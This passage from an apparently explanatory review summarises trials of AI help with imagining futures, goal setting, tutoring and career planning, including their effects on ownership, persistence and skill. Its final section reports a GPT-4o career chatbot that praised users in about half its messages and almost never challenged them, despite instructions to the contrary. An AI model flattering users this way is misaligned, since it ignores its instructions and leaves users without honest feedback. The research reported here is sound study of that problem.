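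Pat Pataranutaporn, who led the original Future You study, co-wrote this one, so unfamiliarity with the system is unlikely to explain the result. If the researchers split the sample evenly among four groups, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations between any two. The average effect in the earlier experiments on imagining and delay discounting was 0.44, so the trial would probably have detected an effect of that size, but it could have missed a much smaller one.

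The result probably differed because people weren't shown reminders of their imagined future as they made their choices. In the earlier experiments, the screen usually showed a reminder of an event they had imagined. The plan for the chatbot trial, *Interacting with an AI-generated Future Self to Promote Healthy Food Choices* (2025), includes no reminders in either of the tasks that followed the conversation. In one task, people chose between sums such as $15 today and $35 in 13 days. In the other, they chose between snacks while imagining that they would have to eat one immediately. The plan describes a smaller trial with only the future-self chatbot, so some details may have changed.

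One conversation may therefore not be enough to make people think of the future when they next face a choice. Another explanation, mentioned in the plan, is that reminders let participants guess what the experimenters hope to find, so some of the earlier effect would reflect people trying to be helpful. The trial can't separate these explanations, but both give reason to doubt that a single chat will change how someone eats or saves.

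### Whether everyone gets the same future

Even if each user likes the future a model describes, many users could end up imagining similar futures. A person can't notice this from her own conversation. To test for it, a trial would need to ask many people to describe, for example, an ordinary Tuesday ten years from now, half of them alone and half with an assistant, and then compare how similar the descriptions are within each group. None of the trials above did this, and the closest evidence comes from other kinds of writing.

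College admissions essays are perhaps the nearest comparison, since applicants write about themselves. The Greek newspaper To Vima describes experiments in which students used AI either to revise essays they had written before 2022 or to write new ones. Either way, the words became more varied, but the ideas became less varied and less distinctive. The revised essays remained more distinctive than the new ones. If this carries over to imagined futures, users should make their own attempt before asking for help, which also follows from the displacement account.

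The sameness may depend on how people use the model. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports an experiment in which writers received plot ideas from ten AI personas with different backgrounds, tastes and ways of thinking. Their stories were at least as varied as those written without AI. But unlike a plot, a future has to suit the person who will live it, so a wider range of personas might only produce a wider range of unsuitable futures.

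The instructions given to future-self chatbots can also make the futures they describe more alike. The original Future You template presents every user as successful in their chosen career, then has the character tell its happiest family stories and explain how a life project affected other people. Someone who hopes for a quiet life alone would have to persuade the chatbot to depart from these instructions. EFTeacher's instructions fix the form of an event but let the user choose its content, as long as it is something they look forward to.

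*Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) contrasts the aspirations of Iranian schoolgirls with AI-generated futures. It argues that repeated exposure to futures that resemble the present can leave people with fewer ideas for imagining alternatives and make change seem less plausible. The paper does not test this claim experimentally. A test could check whether people who have seen many such futures later imagine a narrower range of their own without a model's help.

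## Trials of AI help with goals and plans

Someone who has pictured a future still has to choose goals and work out steps, and an assistant can list both within seconds. Three trials published in 2026, each with about 500 people, tested this kind of help. In two of them, the researchers asked people two weeks later what they had done about their goals.

### What counts as a well-made goal

Coaches and managers often judge goals against the SMART checklist, which grew out of a 1981 management article by George Doran. Its usual modern criteria are that a goal be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "Improve my running" has no deadline and no measure of success. "Run 5 km in under 20 minutes by 1 December" has both, although it may not be achievable for the person who sets it.

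If-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions, cover the next stage. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, these plans probably work by making the "if" situation easier to notice and linking it closely to the "then" action. The same article cites a meta-analysis of 94 studies in which if-then plans had an average effect size of 0.65 on reaching goals. They work better for people who are strongly motivated to reach the goal.

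In the interviews for *Implementation intentions as an acceptable health behaviour change strategy*, people with a lower socio-economic position found it easy to come up with if-then plans for their health, but the plans often weren't concrete or lacked the if-then structure. A language model can correct both faults. But a goal can do well on both checklists even if the person doesn't want it very much.

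### Writing three goals or receiving them

For *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 US adults who had made no resolutions for 2026. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year, including where their time and energy had gone and what had felt rewarding or frustrating. The researchers then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group read a short explanation of SMART goals and wrote three of their own, each 30 to 50 words long. For the other group, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 used each person's reflection to write three first-person goals of the same length, which the person then retyped word for word.

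Another AI model scored the goals against the SMART checklist. Human raters scored 90 of the goals and also gave the AI's goals much higher marks. The participants gave the other ratings in the table.

| Average rating | Wrote their own goals | Received AI goals | Difference (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMART quality (1–5) | 3.70 | 4.69 | 2.26 |
| Ownership (1–7) | 6.22 | 4.19 | 1.38 |
| Commitment (1–7) | 6.05 | 4.53 | 1.19 |
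| Importance (1–7) | 6.30 | 4.92 | 1.13 |
| Confidence of success (1–7) | 5.70 | 4.98 | 0.62 |
| Difficulty (1–7) | 4.66 | 4.09 | 0.41 |
| Clarity (1–7) | 6.07 | 6.18 | 0.15 (not significant) |

People who received AI goals were less confident of success, even though they thought their goals were easier. Chi and colleagues had expected the better-formed goals to make people at least as confident.

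Two weeks later, 332 of the participants answered a second survey. Among those who had written their own goals, 72.8% said they had taken at least one concrete action on two or more of their goals, compared with 46.6% of those who had received AI goals.

Before seeing their goals again, participants wrote down what they remembered of them. As the generation effect would predict, those who had written their own goals recalled both the topics and the details more accurately, although the AI's goals contained more numbers and deadlines, which might have served as reminders. The result for details is harder to interpret than the one for topics, because a more detailed goal leaves more to forget.

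### How much ownership explains

Chi and colleagues attribute the gap to a loss of psychological ownership. They draw on a theory that Jon Pierce, Tatiana Kostova and Kurt Dirks published in 2001, in which people come to feel that something is theirs by controlling it, investing themselves in it and knowing it well. People do all three when they write a goal, but they can agree with one without doing any of them. The office worker who is considering nursing might agree that "finish a biology course by June" suits her but still feel that someone else set it.

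The researchers tested this idea with mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through another variable. In this analysis, lower ownership accounted for at least 84% of the AI group's lower commitment, importance and confidence, and SMART quality for none of it. These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because participants gave all the ratings in one sitting and some of the questions nearly repeat each other. For example, one of the ownership statements was "I feel like these are *my* goals", and the importance statement was "I feel that this goal reflects what I truly want".

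The link between ownership and action is more informative, because the two were measured two weeks apart, but it is also weaker. Ownership accounted for 32% of the effect on action, and the 95% interval for that indirect effect only just excluded zero. Chi and colleagues consider the causal direction unambiguous because people rated their ownership before they could act. But something else could have affected both ownership and action. For example, someone who already swam every week would probably feel that a swimming goal was their own, and would also have gone swimming by the second survey.

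The AI goals reduced ownership most among people with low self-efficacy, who generally doubt that they can manage what they set out to do, but the drop was also large among confident people. The published estimates imply that ownership fell by roughly 2.5 points on the seven-point scale for people one standard deviation below the average in self-efficacy, and by roughly 1.6 points for people one standard deviation above it.

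Chi and colleagues warn that people who doubt themselves are also the most likely to ask an AI for help with their goals. Their experiment did not test this, since participants could not choose whether to use AI. Their claim is plausible, though, because self-doubt led players to set more reminders in Gilbert's computer game.

### Other explanations for the gap

The experiment was meant to test the effect of who writes a goal, but GPT-5.2 also chose the goals. It based them on a description of the person's past year, which might not have mentioned what the person wanted from the next one. A woman who wrote about her workload might have received a goal of leaving the office by six when she wanted to leave the job. If the model had only improved the wording of goals that people had chosen themselves, they might have lost much less of their sense of ownership.

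Participants also had to accept the goals unchanged, whereas an ordinary user who dislikes a goal can change it or ask for another. No group wrote goals together with the model, so the results apply only to people who accept finished goals. Chi and colleagues argue that having participants retype the goals made their test conservative, since people tend to value things more when they have put effort into them. But copying someone else's words could also annoy people or remind them that the words weren't theirs.

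Studies of other kinds of writing suggest that people feel more ownership of AI-assisted work when they contribute more to it. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2025), Nikhita Joshi and Daniel Vogel had people write short stories themselves or write prompts of various lengths for an AI. People who wrote longer prompts felt more ownership of the story, up to a point, and their comments suggested that they had also thought harder about the plot. Penn State describes an experiment with writing tasks in which people worked alone, collaborated with AI or copied its answers. Copying reduced feelings of ownership by nearly 20%.

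The study also lacked a comparison group that set no goals, so it can't show whether the AI goals discouraged people or just helped them less than writing their own would have. The 46.6% who acted on at least two AI goals might be a larger share than would have done those things without any goals.

Participants also reported their own actions. People who had written a goal may have been keener to say they had acted on it, although they had to describe what they had done. A vaguer goal also makes action easier to claim, since a short walk counts more obviously towards "getting fitter" than towards running 5 km in under 20 minutes. The 29.4% of participants who did not return are less of a concern, because similar shares dropped out of both groups and those who left had started with about the same ownership and commitment as those who stayed.

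None of these problems seems large enough to explain a gap of 26 percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that people follow through less on goals a model chose and wrote for them than on goals they chose and wrote themselves. It does not show whether choosing or writing matters more.

### Better plans but less commitment

In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues (2026) tested chatbot help that leaves the choice of goal to the user. In December 2024, 543 people in the United Kingdom each set a goal and an if-then plan using one of five chatbots. Their goals included running a marathon, getting a promotion and learning to program.

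The simplest chatbot worked like a form, showing two fixed messages about what makes a good goal and a good plan and recording the user's answers. A second, also without a language model, took users through the task in small scripted steps. A third added examples that GPT-4o had tailored to the user's goal. A fourth used GPT-4o to check each answer and ask for anything missing, such as a deadline, before moving on. It was instructed not to suggest anything or add new information to the goal. The last chatbot combined the steps, examples and checks.

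| Chatbot | Goal specificity (0–4) | Plan quality (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 | 5.87 |
| Scripted steps | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 | 5.56 |
| Steps and examples | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 | 5.52 |
| Steps and checks | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 | 5.36 |
| Steps, examples and checks | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 | 5.22 |

The scripted steps improved goals and plans, and the checks improved them further. The tailored examples alone added nothing to the scripted steps. Being asked for a missing deadline seems to have helped people more than reading three sample goals did.

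The scoring exaggerates the improvement in plans. Raters gave zero to any plan that was not in if-then form, even one like "I will run tomorrow at 6pm", which states an action and a time. The chatbots that checked plans also required the same features that the raters were looking for, so the high scores reflect how well people plan with help. Schimpf and colleagues did not ask anyone to set a second goal without a chatbot, which would have shown whether people had learned what to include.

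People who used the last chatbot were less committed to their goals than people who used the form. The paper's main text puts the difference at 0.10 points, which is not statistically significant, but an appendix puts it at 0.24, which is significant and much closer to the difference between the group averages. The chatbot's users also had a significantly weaker intention to act.

Schimpf and colleagues suggest that working out the details showed people how much effort their goals would take, or that the chatbot's demands made the goals feel less like their own. If the first explanation is right, the drop in commitment could be useful. Someone who realises within 15 minutes that she doesn't want to train for a marathon avoids months of half-hearted training. Mental contrasting can lead people to give up a goal in much the same way. The researchers did not follow people up, so nobody knows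 whether the less committed users achieved less.

The language model may not have caused the whole drop. Commitment was also slightly lower with the scripted steps, which used no AI, though that smaller difference may be due to chance. The language model may even have prevented a larger drop. People felt more human contact when a chatbot used a language model, and those who felt more of it were more committed.

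### An AI coach and a page of questions

Two members of the same team then tested whether talking to a chatbot helps people make progress on their goals. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026) randomly assigned 517 employed adults in the United Kingdom and the United States to three groups. Everyone had to set three career goals for the coming month.

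One group just typed in their goals. A second group first answered written questions about their career so far, the activities that gave them energy, their priorities and any upcoming constraints. They then drafted goals and checked whether each was something they wanted to do or only felt they should do. The app required them to spend at least 20 minutes on this. The third group discussed much the same topics with "Leon", a career coach built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, and worked out their goals with it. The conversations averaged about 22 minutes.

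The analysis covered the 323 people who passed the attention checks and returned two weeks later. They rated their progress by responding to statements such as "I feel like I am on track with my goal plan".

| | No support | Written questions | AI coach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress after two weeks (1–7) | 3.02 | 3.34 | 3.45 |
| Goal specificity (0–4) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 2.04 |
| Goals unrelated to career | 13.2% | 10.6% | 40.3% |
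| Felt accountability after two weeks (1–7) | 2.90 | 3.18 | 3.32 |

People who used the coach made significantly more progress than people who had no support (d = 0.33), but not significantly more than people who answered the written questions (d = 0.08). The written questions produced about three-quarters of the coach's gain over no support, although this smaller gain was not statistically significant (d = 0.24). The published figures imply a 95% interval for the difference between the coach and the questions that runs from 0.25 points in favour of the questions to 0.48 in favour of the coach, so conversation could still have a modest benefit.

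The coach's clearest advantage was in accountability, the feeling of having to answer for one's progress. Immediately after setting their goals, people who had talked to the coach felt more accountable than those who had answered the questions (d = 0.43). The researchers think that when a chatbot asks follow-up questions and invites people to check in later, they respond to it somewhat as they would to a human coach.

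The coach's users rated their accountability 0.51 points higher than the questionnaire group did, and each extra point of accountability went with 0.29 points more progress. The mediation analysis multiplies these figures to get an indirect effect of 0.15 points (95% interval 0.04 to 0.31). Without this effect, the coach would have had essentially no advantage over the questionnaire.

However, only the first of the two numbers comes from random assignment. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and make more progress, in which case the effect of raising someone's sense of accountability would be smaller than 0.29. Accountability also did not significantly explain the coach's advantage over no support, the one comparison in which the coach clearly improved progress. After two weeks, participants who had used the coach felt barely more accountable than those who had answered the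 written questions. A reminder from the coach might have sustained the feeling, and participants in all three groups asked for reminders or check-ins.

Uneven dropout complicates the comparison. During the first session, 53 people left the questionnaire group, probably because of the 20-minute minimum, compared with 31 from the other two groups combined. Those who stayed in that group may have been unusually determined, which would make the written questions look more effective than they are. Twenty-four of the 105 people without support left no written goals, compared with none of the coach's users, so some of the coach's advantage may come from getting people to write something down.

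The coach's users also set different kinds of goals. Many concerned fitness or money, because the coach was instructed to follow the user's lead when something mattered more than work. Easier goals don't seem to explain the result, since the coach's users who set goals outside work made about the same progress as those who didn't. The coach's users did not see their goals as a better match for their interests and values than the other groups did, even though the conversation was partly meant to bring these out.

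### Who writes the goal and what the comparison group does

In the experiment with GPT-5.2, the model chose and worded every goal, and commitment was 1.19 standard deviations lower than among people who wrote their own. People who used the last of the five chatbots chose their own goals and revised them in response to its questions, and their commitment was about 0.4 standard deviations lower than among people who used a form. People who worked out their goals with the career coach were about as committed as people in either comparison group. This ordering is only suggestive because the trials used different scales and comparisons. But it fits the idea that people lose less motivation when they do more of the choosing and writing themselves.

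Chi and colleagues recommend that an AI guide users through the SMART checklist or revise their drafts instead of writing the goal for them. This advice is sensible, but they did not test it. The chatbot that only checked answers came close to guiding users through the checklist, and its users were still less committed than people who filled in a form. Having users write their own goals may therefore reduce the loss of motivation without eliminating it.

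How good an assistant looks depends heavily on the comparison group. The table shows what each group did in the two trials with a follow-up and in a smaller study of an exercise app.

| What people did with AI | What the comparison group did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Retyped three AI-written goals | Wrote three goals themselves | Less action with AI |
| Set goals with a career coach | Typed in goals without support | More progress with AI |
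| Set goals with a career coach | Answered written questions, then set goals | No significant difference in progress |
| Planned exercise with an app and an AI coach | Used a version of the app without the language model | No short-term difference in exercise |

The last row comes from *Bloom* (2025), a four-week study of 54 people. Both groups, one with an AI coach and one without, exercised much more than before, and the number of people who reached the recommended 150 minutes a week doubled. Without the comparison group, the researchers could easily have credited the coach with these gains. The coach's users did report more enjoyment, more self-confidence and a greater sense of control over their goals, which might help them keep exercising beyond the four weeks.

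These results suggest that a page of good questions could help the office worker nearly as much as an AI coach, provided she answers them. Many people in the career trial abandoned the questions, so a chatbot that keeps her talking for 22 minutes may be worth using for that reason alone. She would probably do worse if she asked it for three finished goals and copied them into her calendar.

Whether someone follows through on a plan is evidence about their motivation, but only indirect evidence about their ability to imagine their future. Someone could complete every step of a nursing application without picturing a day on the ward, or could picture that day in detail and never apply, as people sometimes do when a pleasant fantasy takes the place of effort.

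The memory result from Chi and colleagues is the most relevant to imagination. If people build imagined events from memories, goals they soon forget will give them less material. But remembering the wording of a goal is very different from imagining an event, and none of the trials asked participants to describe an imagined event.

The trials also don't show whether AI help makes people better or worse at setting goals alone. If the displacement account is right, people given finished goals would do worse the next time because they had missed the practice. People whose chatbot had kept asking for deadlines might do better, if they had started asking themselves for deadlines. The researchers could have tested this at the two-week follow-up by asking everyone to write one more goal without help.

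## Experiments that take the AI away

Researchers who study schoolwork have run the kind of test that the goal-setting trials left out. Some people practise a task with an AI assistant and others without one, and then everyone solves the same new problems without AI. The final scores measure how well each group does unaided, at least on that day.

The comparison group in such an experiment practises for the same amount of time, so if the AI group does worse at the end, its members may have learned less without losing any ability they already had.

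### Fractions and reading after a few minutes with an assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, from April 2026, reports three experiments with adults in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given it each solution in advance, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers removed the assistant without warning for the last three problems. Pay did not depend on the score and anyone could skip a problem, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

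The second experiment repeated the first with better controls. In the third, people answered five reading comprehension questions with or without GPT-5 and then three more alone. The table gives the results for the final three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / no AI) | Skipped (AI group / no AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% (d = 0.45) | 20% / 11% (d = 0.27) |
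| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% / 77% (d = 0.20) | 10% / 7% (not significant) |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% (d = 0.42) | 8% / 1% (d = 0.42) |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone with AI who was bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying from GPT-5. In all, they excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, they used a short test before anyone had the assistant, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

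In the second experiment, the comparison group also had a sidebar that was later removed, in case the change of screen itself put people off. But this sidebar contained only solutions they had already seen, so losing it was much less disruptive than losing an assistant that answered everything. Part of the gap between the groups could therefore still reflect a brief period of readjustment.

At the end of the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

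| Main use of the assistant | Share of AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| (Comparison group) | | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as people who had practised without AI, while those who asked for answers did clearly worse. But people chose for themselves what to ask for, so this doesn't show that hints are safe. The four groups had similar scores on the opening test, but it contained only the easiest kind of problem and could have missed differences in skill on harder ones. The people who ignored the assistant later beat the comparison group by 12 points. An assistant they never used can hardly have taught them that much, so they were probably better at fractions, or keener, from the start. The people who asked only for hints may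 have been too.

The paper suggests two reasons why people gave up sooner. Instant answers may change how long people expect a problem to take, which makes working alone feel slow. People who never struggle with a problem alone also don't find out what they can manage. The experiments tested neither explanation. Participants took the final problems immediately after losing the assistant, so it is unknown whether the effect would have lasted an hour or a day.

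### Thinking before asking

Two later experiments examined more closely how people use help. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 American graduates logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order using five clues. Participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. Those with help could press a button to have a simulated AI, which was always right, reveal the position of one object. They lost a fraction of a point each time they used it.

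For each puzzle, the researchers measured the share of time people spent working before they first pressed the button. Someone who thought for three minutes and then asked for four positions would have a high share and many requests. People with higher shares improved more. An extra minute of independent work, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster solutions in the final phase. The number of requests was unrelated to improvement.

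This link is a correlation, and its 95% interval only just excluded zero. People who like puzzles may both wait longer before asking for help and learn more. The randomised part of the experiment gave a less clear result. People without the button gained 1.95 correct placements per minute between the first and last phases, compared with 1.32 for people who could get help cheaply, but that difference passed only a lenient statistical test. In the final phase, the cheap-help group was as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help and 87 for those whose help had cost more. Having the button therefore did not in itself slow people down.

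Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, tried to change how people used an assistant without restricting it. They had 704 adults in the United Kingdom practise ten fraction problems and then solve six alone. The assistant gave guidance by default and a full answer only if someone explicitly asked. After each problem, some participants read a short AI-written note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer the more help they had asked for.

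People who had asked for a full answer asked for another on the next problem 55.9% of the time with the notes and 69.7% of the time without them. But about the same share of each group asked for at least one full answer (38% with the notes and 39% with only the assistant). The notes seem to have made people less likely to keep asking for full answers, but not less likely to start. This analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs repeating.

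People who received the notes also solved five or six percentage points more of the final problems than people who had the assistant without them. The planned tests for this result and for the overall drop in requests for answers allowed for a change in only one direction. Both results would have narrowly missed significance under the more usual two-sided test. The group that received only the notes scored 67%, close to the 65% scored by people who had practised without AI. The notes may therefore have protected people's practice, but there is no sign that they made it better than practising without AI. The points system reduced use of the assistant but did not raise scores.

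Participants who had the assistant without notes or penalties scored 62%, which was not significantly below the 65%. Maier and colleagues point out that fewer than 40% of this group ever asked for a full answer. Their participants also knew from the start that they would take a test alone, whereas in the April experiments the assistant was removed without warning. The warning may have made a difference, as it did for the students who copied arrangements of pictures.

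### Practice that did no detectable harm, or helped

The best-known trial of this kind took place in high school mathematics classes in Turkey. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues compared 17 classrooms without AI, 13 with an ordinary chatbot and 14 with a tutoring version designed to guide students rather than give them solutions. Students practised and, minutes later, took an exam without AI on matching problems. In their October 2026 reanalysis, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues give the results as differences from the classrooms without AI on a scale of 0 to 100.

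| | Practice with AI | Exam without AI | 95% interval for the exam, reanalysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | +13.7 | −5.4 | −12.4 to +1.5 |
| Tutor version | +36.1 | −0.4 | −4.2 to +3.3 |

In the original analysis, the chatbot's harm to exam scores was statistically significant. The reanalysis produced the same estimate with more uncertainty. Students in one classroom share a teacher and a timetable, so 44 classrooms provide much less independent information than the 2,848 sets of scores suggest. Six of the 13 chatbot classrooms also had teachers who taught no class in another group, which makes it hard to separate the chatbot's effect from the teacher's. After corrections for the small number of classrooms, the confidence interval for the effect includes zero.

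The ordinary chatbot may still have done harm, since the data are as compatible with a 12-point loss as with a tiny gain. But the trial is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, both for that harm and for the idea that a tutor's hints prevent it. The tutor's 5-point exam advantage over the chatbot is no longer significant either. The best-supported finding is the 36-point gain in practice, which was followed by no detectable gain on an exam taken minutes later. A teacher who looked only at the practice scores could have overestimated how much the students had learned.

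An experiment on writing fits the displacement account less well. Lira and colleagues had people practise cover letters with an AI tool that showed them high-quality examples. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, report that these people put less effort into practising but later wrote better letters alone, outperforming both people who had used web search and people who had received personal feedback from human editors. So doing less of the work does not always mean learning less. A person can learn many of the conventions of cover letters from a good example.

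*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a review of the wider evidence, found similarly uneven results. Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford wrote it for the AI Hub for Education, drawing on a collection of 1,686 papers, of which 52 met their standard for testing cause and effect. AI seemed more likely to support learning when students used it to understand material than when it produced work for them, though neither use helped consistently. Schwartz (2026) reported on the review for Education Week in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*

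One study in the review looked at an online mathematics platform where students could easily paste text problems into a chatbot, but not problems based on graphs. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time practising the text problems than the graph problems, and did worse on the text problems in supervised tests. In other studies, American college students who used ordinary chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better on tests taken without AI. Some gains lasted for three days to a week, but Walker and colleagues found no evidence on whether AI produces long-term gains. They also found that students often enjoyed learning with AI more even when they learned no more, which is a reason not to rely on users' ratings of a future-self chatbot.

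The economist David Deming is more optimistic. In *The education of an AI skeptic* (2026), he counts 49 of 75 studies as broadly positive, 16 as mixed or null and 10 as negative. This count gives equal weight to very different comparisons. In a Sierra Leone trial he praises, students with an AI tool learned much more mathematics than students who had their usual lessons, but this doesn't show that they learned more than they would have from the same amount of extra practice without AI. Deming advises people to do their own thinking first. Kewenig and colleagues cite an experiment that supports this advice, in which students who had to come up with ideas before consulting a language model made the largest gains on a later task without it.

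### From fractions to a person's own future

None of the studies covered here took an AI assistant away and then tested how well people could imagine their future, plan their lives or remember their intentions. The closest are the experiments on route planning and reminders, which removed much simpler tools.

Kewenig and colleagues removed a planning aid but left the AI in place. In their experiment, 297 office workers and other professionals wrote two briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half of them also had panels that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts. On the second brief, without the panels, these workers still wrote better briefs than the others and gave the AI clearer goals. Scaffolding should have this kind of lasting benefit, although the workers rated the AI as less helpful when it had the panels. But the experiment didn't test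 whether they could plan without AI, and dividing up a document is very different from deciding how to live.

Any conclusion about imagining therefore rests on analogy, and the analogy with fractions is poor in several ways. Someone who asks for 5/6 − 1/3 and reads "1/2" has nothing left to do, but when the office worker who is considering nursing reads a paragraph about her first night shift, she can still object that she would never be so calm, so part of the imagining is left to her.

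People may also learn less from practice when there is no right answer. In the fraction experiments, people saw the correct solution after a mistake, which helped those working alone to improve. Someone imagining a future day gets no such correction. If people improve little with each unaided attempt at imagining, skipping one should have little effect on their ability.

However, Maier and colleagues cite a study in which AI help with open-ended, creative tasks made people less creative when they later worked without it. In a medical training experiment that Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe, an AI gave good advice on most cases but was consistently wrong about one type. When trainees later worked alone, those who had received its advice made errors on 26% of such cases, compared with 1% for those who had not. They also leaned towards the AI's mistake in ambiguous cases they had never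 seen. An assistant that kept describing the same kind of successful life might similarly shape what its users imagine afterwards, and this influence would be harder to detect because an imagined future has no right answer to check it against.

The strongest reason to expect a smaller effect is that people imagine their future all day without tools. An adult may do only a dozen fraction problems in a month, so an assistant that solves them replaces nearly all of that month's practice. Adults have also been imagining their future since childhood, whereas these experiments mostly measured what people learned or brushed up in a single session. The evidence that people lose established skills is weaker. Maier and colleagues cite a study in which experienced doctors, after months of working with AI, found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it, but the study was observational,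 so something else that changed over those months may explain the decline.

An AI assistant can displace activities other than the task it helps with. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, discusses a randomised trial with 2,379 American undergraduates. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and participation in the course's online system by 0.90. The researchers who ran the trial suggest that the tutor may have drawn students away from other learning activities. The equivalent for the office worker would be to stop talking to her sister about nursing because she has already discussed it with the assistant.

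Planning is closer to schoolwork than imagining is. People rarely draw up a five-year timetable in idle moments, so an assistant that writes one may replace most of the practice they would have had. Users could also learn the conventions of a timetable, such as putting steps in order and allowing for delays, from a good example, as people did with cover letters. A vivid example scene might also help with imagining, if it showed someone who thinks only of "a fulfilling job" what it means to picture a particular day.

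The tendency to give up sooner could carry over more easily than any loss of skill, because it doesn't depend on forgetting how to do something. A first attempt to picture an unfamiliar life is usually vague, and it takes a minute or two of effort to get from "busy, I suppose" to a ward, a colleague and a missed bedtime. Someone used to receiving a finished scene in seconds might stop at the vague answer. In the recombination task, she would then produce few episodic details in her three minutes, even if she could have produced many more by continuing.

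## What conversation records show about assisted life planning

In a trial that Serena Soh and colleagues reported in 2026, young adults worked on their career plans for four days, either by talking to a chatbot or by answering much the same questions in a written journal. Afterward, the chatbot users were slightly less settled than the journal writers. The researchers had kept every message, so they could look for an explanation in the conversations.

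### Four days with a chatbot or a journal

Soh and colleagues ran the trial twice in 2025, first with 165 students and then with a national sample of young Americans, 224 of whom finished it. Nepal and colleagues, a team that includes Soh, describe the design. In four exercises, everyone chose a career goal, picked an obstacle and a strategy for dealing with it, turned the strategy into three dated steps, and finally pictured their future selves and the people who would support them. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, and a typical session in the larger study took about 20 minutes. The two groups in that study each wrote about 1,400 words per person.

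Daily surveys suggested that the exercises helped in both groups. The differences between the groups appeared in questionnaires after the four days and again a month later.

| Outcome in the larger study | Chatbot users compared with journal writers |
|---|---|
| Exploring one's plans in depth | −0.08 |
| Identifying with one's commitments | −0.07 |
| Making career commitments | −0.07 |
| Making commitments in general | −0.05 |
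| Sense that life has purpose and meaning | −0.08 |
| Career doubt | +0.04 |
| Career flexibility | +0.06 |
| Exploring a broad range of careers (a month later) | +0.13 |

These standardised coefficients are all small. Depending on which variables the researchers standardised, a coefficient of 0.04 means the groups differed by 0.04 or about 0.08 standard deviations. Even with the larger figure, the average chatbot user was more doubtful than only about 53% of the journal writers. Career doubt was also an exploratory outcome, which the researchers had not preregistered.

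The chatbot's users were not clearly worse off. The exercises were meant to help people commit to a career, and the journal did this slightly better. But a 25-year-old who is still considering three careers may be wiser than one who has settled on the first. Soh and colleagues reported the gains in flexibility and broad exploration without judging whether they were good. The lower sense of purpose is harder to see as a benefit.

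The outcomes were people's ratings of their identity, careers and well-being. Although everyone pictured a future self in the last exercise, nobody had to imagine a new event alone afterwards.

### How people and models coded the conversations

Nepal and colleagues coded all 17,930 messages that 185 users and the chatbot exchanged across both studies. They checked the chatbot's messages for nine behaviors, including asking an open question, praising, giving advice, challenging the user and asking for a decision. They also recorded whether each user message explored options or committed to one, how certain it sounded and whether it contained an insight.

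Two people practised on 40 messages and then independently coded 200 more. The researchers tested four language models on the messages where the two people agreed, and chose two to label the remaining messages. One model labelled ten of the twelve categories, and the other labelled challenges and insights, which require judging whether an idea came from the chatbot or the user.

A challenge had to introduce a doubt the user had not raised. For example, the chatbot might ask a user who was happy with a plan what would happen if nobody bought the work. Asking a user who was worried about money to say more counted as a follow-up question. The human coders agreed less on challenges than on any other category.

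### Plenty of praise and almost no challenge

In the larger study, the chatbot's instructions told it not to be "overly agreeable" and to ask "gently challenging" questions. It praised or reassured users in 51.7% of its messages and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half of the users received no challenge in any session.

The praise figure includes brief openers such as "Great". Without these, the chatbot still praised people in about a third of its messages. It praised them about as often when they gave a minimal answer as when they described a difficulty, and most often just after they committed to something.

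The figure for challenges is less certain than it looks. The published agreement scores imply that the human coders, on average, found challenges in five or six of the 100 chatbot messages they coded, several times the model's rate for the full record. But challenges were rare by either count, and asking the chatbot for them seems to have made no difference, since the rate was 1.1% in the smaller study, where the instructions did not mention challenging.

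The chatbot was better at following rules that can be checked by counting. When told to limit replies to two sentences, it did so in 72% of them. Nepal and colleagues therefore suggest replacing a rule such as "do not be overly agreeable" with a limit of one phrase of praise per message, though they did not test whether this would work.

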